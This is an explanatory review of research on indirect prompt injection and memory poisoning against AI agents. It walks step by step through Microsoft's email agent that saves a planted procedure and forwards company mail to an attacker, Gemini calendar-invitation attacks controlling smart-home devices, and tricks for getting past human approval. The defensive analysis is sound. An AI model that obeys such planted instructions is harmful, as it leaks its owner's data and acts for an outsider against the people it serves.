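Laboratory tests can't settle Dehghanpisheh's claim, because it was about what attackers choose to do. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for indirect injections on the public web. Researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, for phrases common in known injections. They then had Gemini judge whether each passage was out of place, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

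Much of what remained was not criminal. Some site owners hid instructions that changed an assistant's tone as a joke or asked it to add useful context to summaries. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors, or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lists site owners and contributors, along with adversaries, as people who can plant instructions in web pages.

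Google found a few injections meant to steal data and several meant to delete the files on a user's machine. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google thought the file-deleting example was unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques researchers had published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so this could be a rise from a few dozen pages or from many thousands. The figure also counts only attempts, since a scan of web pages can detect planted instructions but not whether any assistant read them, obeyed them or harmed anyone.

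The method probably also makes attackers look less skilled than they are, because a search for familiar phrases finds clumsy injections more easily than careful ones. The email in the EchoLeak attack, for example, never mentioned AI. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, as well as private email, where an attacker targeting a particular company would be more likely to strike.

With those limits, Google's findings fit what Dehghanpisheh said in 2024. Google gives a similar explanation, that attackers weigh effort against benefit and that injections used to be difficult and unreliable. It expects this to change soon, because agents can now do more for whoever controls them and attackers can use AI to automate their work. But the scan didn't compare prompt injection with impersonating employees, which Dehghanpisheh considered easier, so it can't show which is more worthwhile for attackers.

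## May 2025: an email agent with a poisoned memory

In May 2025 Lemos reported on a taxonomy of AI agent failures published on April 24 by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. His main example was an email agent that saves an attacker's instruction in its memory and later forwards company mail to the attacker.

Microsoft's researchers had demonstrated this attack on an agent they built for the purpose. It worked on four out of ten relevant emails until they changed the agent's instructions. Lemos gave no figures. Later research has confirmed that a single poisoned message can affect an agent's work long afterwards, but how often this happens depends heavily on how the agent's memory works.

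### The four most immediate problems

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists 27 failure modes. Ten are "novel" failures, which arise only in agents. The other 17 are "existing" failures, which also affect other AI systems but become more likely or more harmful in agents. The team drew on tests of Microsoft's own agents, reviews by other groups in the company and interviews with outside developers, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

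Pete Bryan, who led the work, told Lemos that four of the 27 were "more immediate challenges":

- Agent compromise, in which an attacker gives an existing agent new instructions or swaps in a model the attacker controls. In Microsoft's example, the attacker gets an agent's instructions changed so that it refuses all later requests, and the next user can't get anything done.
- Indirect prompt injection, the hidden instructions of Lemos's 2023 article. Bryan and colleagues call it potentially the most significant failure of all, because agents read so much outside content and because it can lead to the other failures.
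- Bypass of human approval, in which a harmful action gets past the person who is supposed to check it. An attacker might cause so many approval requests that the user stops reading them.
- Memory poisoning, in which the attacker plants something in the agent's memory that affects its later tasks.

The article's headline says that agents "fail in novel ways", and Lemos opened with the ten new categories of failure. Of Bryan's four priorities, only agent compromise is in one of those categories. Lemos didn't mention that Microsoft files the other three under existing failures. A security manager could have finished the article worried about rogue agents impersonating one another, when Bryan's priorities were mostly known attacks that agents had made worse.

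### How the email attack worked

Bryan and colleagues built the agent with LangChain and LangGraph, two toolkits for developing LLM applications, and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It could answer an incoming email, ignore it or notify its owner. Its memory had separate areas for procedures, past events and facts, and the agent decided when to save or look up information.

The attack had four steps:

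1. The attacker sends an email. The example in the paper looks like a routine question from a colleague about gaps in some software documentation. It also asks the recipient to adopt a new procedure of forwarding replies about the company's code to a certain address.
2. The agent saves the procedure in its memory of facts. Nothing checks whether the owner wants it.
3. Later, someone sends a harmless question about the code. The agent searches its memory for background and finds the saved procedure, because it concerns the same subject.
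4. The agent answers the question and forwards the correspondence to the attacker.

The attacker has to write only once, and each later email about the code can trigger another leak. When the request to forward mail was worded plainly, the agent often mentioned the forwarding in its reply, which the owner might notice. A more careful wording got it to reply normally and then forward the thread separately. The agent also kept handling unrelated email correctly, so the owner would have seen no drop in quality.

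### The success rates

The researchers tested the agent on 30 emails, ten for each of its three possible actions. Only the ten that called for an answer were about the company's code. The agent forwarded four of those. In the other six cases, it answered without checking its memory.

They then changed the system prompt to tell the agent to search its memory before answering any email and to save new information relevant to its owner's work. After that, the agent forwarded more than 80% of the emails.

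The second result matters more to developers because they might well add the new instructions themselves to make an assistant more helpful. The attacker did nothing different. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) later described the same trade-off more generally, noting that saving and retrieving memories more aggressively helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

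Neither percentage is a good estimate for other systems. If the ten emails were independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for four successes would run from about 12% to 74%. The poisoned email arrived before all the others, when the memory held little that could compete with it. In the printed example, the sender's address is at the same company as the recipient's, so a request from a stranger might succeed less often. The agent also had no defense against the attack.

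Lemos covered this in one paragraph, writing that an attacker could "easily" take over such an agent if nobody had hardened it. He was right to include that condition, but he left out both success rates, the size of the test and the fact that the researchers had built the agent themselves. He also left out the change to the system prompt, which was probably the most useful detail for a reader building an agent.

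### Who Lemos quoted

Lemos interviewed only Bryan. The article's other source is the consulting firm McKinsey, whose reports Lemos used to show that companies were enthusiastic about agents but paid less attention to their risks. Giorgio Severi, who led the email case study, does not appear in the article.

Microsoft sells AI agents and also provides tools for testing them. Lemos mentioned two of those tools without pointing out the conflict of interest, and ended the article with the news that one had entered public preview in April. The conflict doesn't undermine the case study much, since the researchers were publicizing a weakness in a kind of product their employer sells. But an independent expert might have asked whether Microsoft's own assistants had the same weakness. Microsoft was still fixing the EchoLeak vulnerability in Copilot at the time.

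### Which step each defense would interrupt

Bryan's first recommendation was to set trust boundaries between an agent's components, where software checks information before passing it to a more trusted part of the system. A boundary between the inbox and the memory would interrupt the second step, because text from an email could no longer be saved as a procedure without being checked. A boundary between the memory and the model could interrupt the third step, for example by withholding anything that originally came from outside the company.

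He also advised companies not to fully trust a model's output. Following this advice would interrupt the fourth step. The model could still try to forward the email, but ordinary software would first check the address against a list or ask the owner.

A log of what the agent saved and sent would let someone discover the planted procedure after the second step, or after the first leak, and delete it, but it wouldn't stop any of the steps. Testing could show developers before release that all four steps work, though it wouldn't block an attack in progress either. They would have to repeat the tests after every change, because a team that tested Microsoft's agent only with its original system prompt would have missed the jump from 40% to more than 80%.

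The article omits the two defenses that Bryan and colleagues proposed specifically for this attack. One requires outside authentication or validation before the agent saves anything, which would interrupt the second step. The other checks whether a retrieved memory is relevant and accurate before the agent uses it, which would interrupt the third step.

Asking the owner for approval can also fail. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which drew on another year of tests, reported that the company's red team exploited bypasses of human approval more consistently than any other failure. Users tired of the requests, or approved a series of small steps that were harmful only in combination. Microsoft now recommends that approval requests describe the action the software is about to take, instead of repeating the agent's description of it. For the email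 agent, that would mean showing the owner the outside address.

### "Invitation Is All You Need": attacks on Google's assistants

The Microsoft case study couldn't show whether a commercial assistant would also act on planted instructions. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested Google's Gemini assistants on the web, in the mobile app and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. In most of the attacks, they hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. The assistant read the title when the user asked about upcoming events.

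Gemini had a separate agent for each service, such as the calendar or smart home devices, and only a central model could start one. This was meant to keep a compromised calendar agent from reaching anything else. But the calendar agent passed the hidden instructions to the central model along with the list of events. The instructions told the model to wait for an ordinary reply from the user, such as "thanks", and then start another agent, so an invitation could open the windows in a smart home, turn on the boiler, stream the user's video over Zoom or send the titles of their meetings to an outside server.

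Nassi and colleagues rated the risk of each attack by combining its worst effect with its likelihood. They rated 10 of their 14 scenarios (71%) high, very high or critical, although their abstract gives 73%. They considered most very likely because an attacker needed little more than a laptop, some computing skill and the victim's email address.

Nassi and colleagues gave memory poisoning their lowest rating. They did not demonstrate it, since Rehberger had already done so on Gemini, and the only harm they considered was disinformation. Leaking a user's email, as Microsoft's test agent did, is a critical harm on their scale. Their low rating therefore applies to only one use of memory poisoning and doesn't contradict Bryan's concern about it.

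The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Google responded by requiring users to confirm more sensitive actions, handling suspicious links more strictly and adding classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google said that it had rerun the original attacks, with many variations, and that the defenses held. It also called the scenarios "theoretical", although the attacks had worked on its own products. The security expert Schneier (2025) called them "practical" in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*.

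Nassi and colleagues estimated that the defenses they proposed would lower every risk to medium or less. They assumed that beating those defenses would take AI expertise, a cluster of processors and months of work. Google based its statement that its actual defenses worked on internal tests.

### Memory poisoning in 2026

Severi and several of his Microsoft colleagues later ran a much larger laboratory test, reported in *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). They added one malicious instruction to something an agent read, then had the agent continue with ordinary tasks in separate sessions. They compared five open-source memory systems, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the main model.

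All five systems were vulnerable. The attacker's instruction took effect in at least one later session in 15% of runs with Mem0 and 46% with A-MEM. After another model refined the instruction's wording for each system, the rates rose to between 30% and 71%.

Most of the systems almost always saved the instruction in some form, but they differed more in what happened afterwards. Graphiti, for example, saved it in 98% of runs but retrieved it for only a third of later tasks, because its searches return short facts that may leave the instruction out. Even when a system retrieved the original, unrefined instruction, the agent followed it at most about a quarter of the time. Microsoft's 2025 agent had also failed to carry out the attack mainly because it didn't check its memory.

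A fuller memory gave some protection. When Yang and colleagues first loaded each system with about 50 harmless conversations, the instruction affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with a system called Letta. So the 2025 test, which used a nearly empty memory, probably favored the attacker. Still, 45% of runs with the Memora system included at least one successful attack.

The test also showed that deleting the original memory entry may not stop the attack. An agent that follows a planted instruction may save a record of what it did, and that record can prompt it to do the same again.

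How well memory poisoning works also depends on the model. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Greshake's 2023 paper, tested models in laboratory setups that imitated the memory features of commercial assistants. The researchers used documents to plant false memories about the user. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 that were meant to change an agent's actions. In tests where a separate program managed the memory, the complete attack changed the assistant's later behavior in 41% to 74% of conversations.

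Some other high success rates depend on generous assumptions. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries and reportedly succeeded more than 70% of the time. It adds that later researchers considered the test conditions idealized. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for giving the attacker direct access to the memory or the agent. One attack through web pages didn't need such access, but it worked only if the agent saved the same text hundreds of times.

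There is less evidence from products in use. Microsoft's red team reported in June 2026 that its indirect injection and memory poisoning attacks had often succeeded against deployed agents, and that it had frequently combined the two. That supports the priorities Bryan gave Lemos a year earlier, although Microsoft named none of the agents and gave no success rates. TechRadar reports that researchers have also demonstrated memory poisoning on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

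Microsoft has also had to deal with memory flaws that outsiders found. Its *Guarding AI memory* (2026) draws on reports from Rehberger, who was the first to find such a flaw, and two other researchers. The first design principle is a check that the 2025 email agent lacked: before saving information, establish where it came from and whether the user meant the assistant to keep it.
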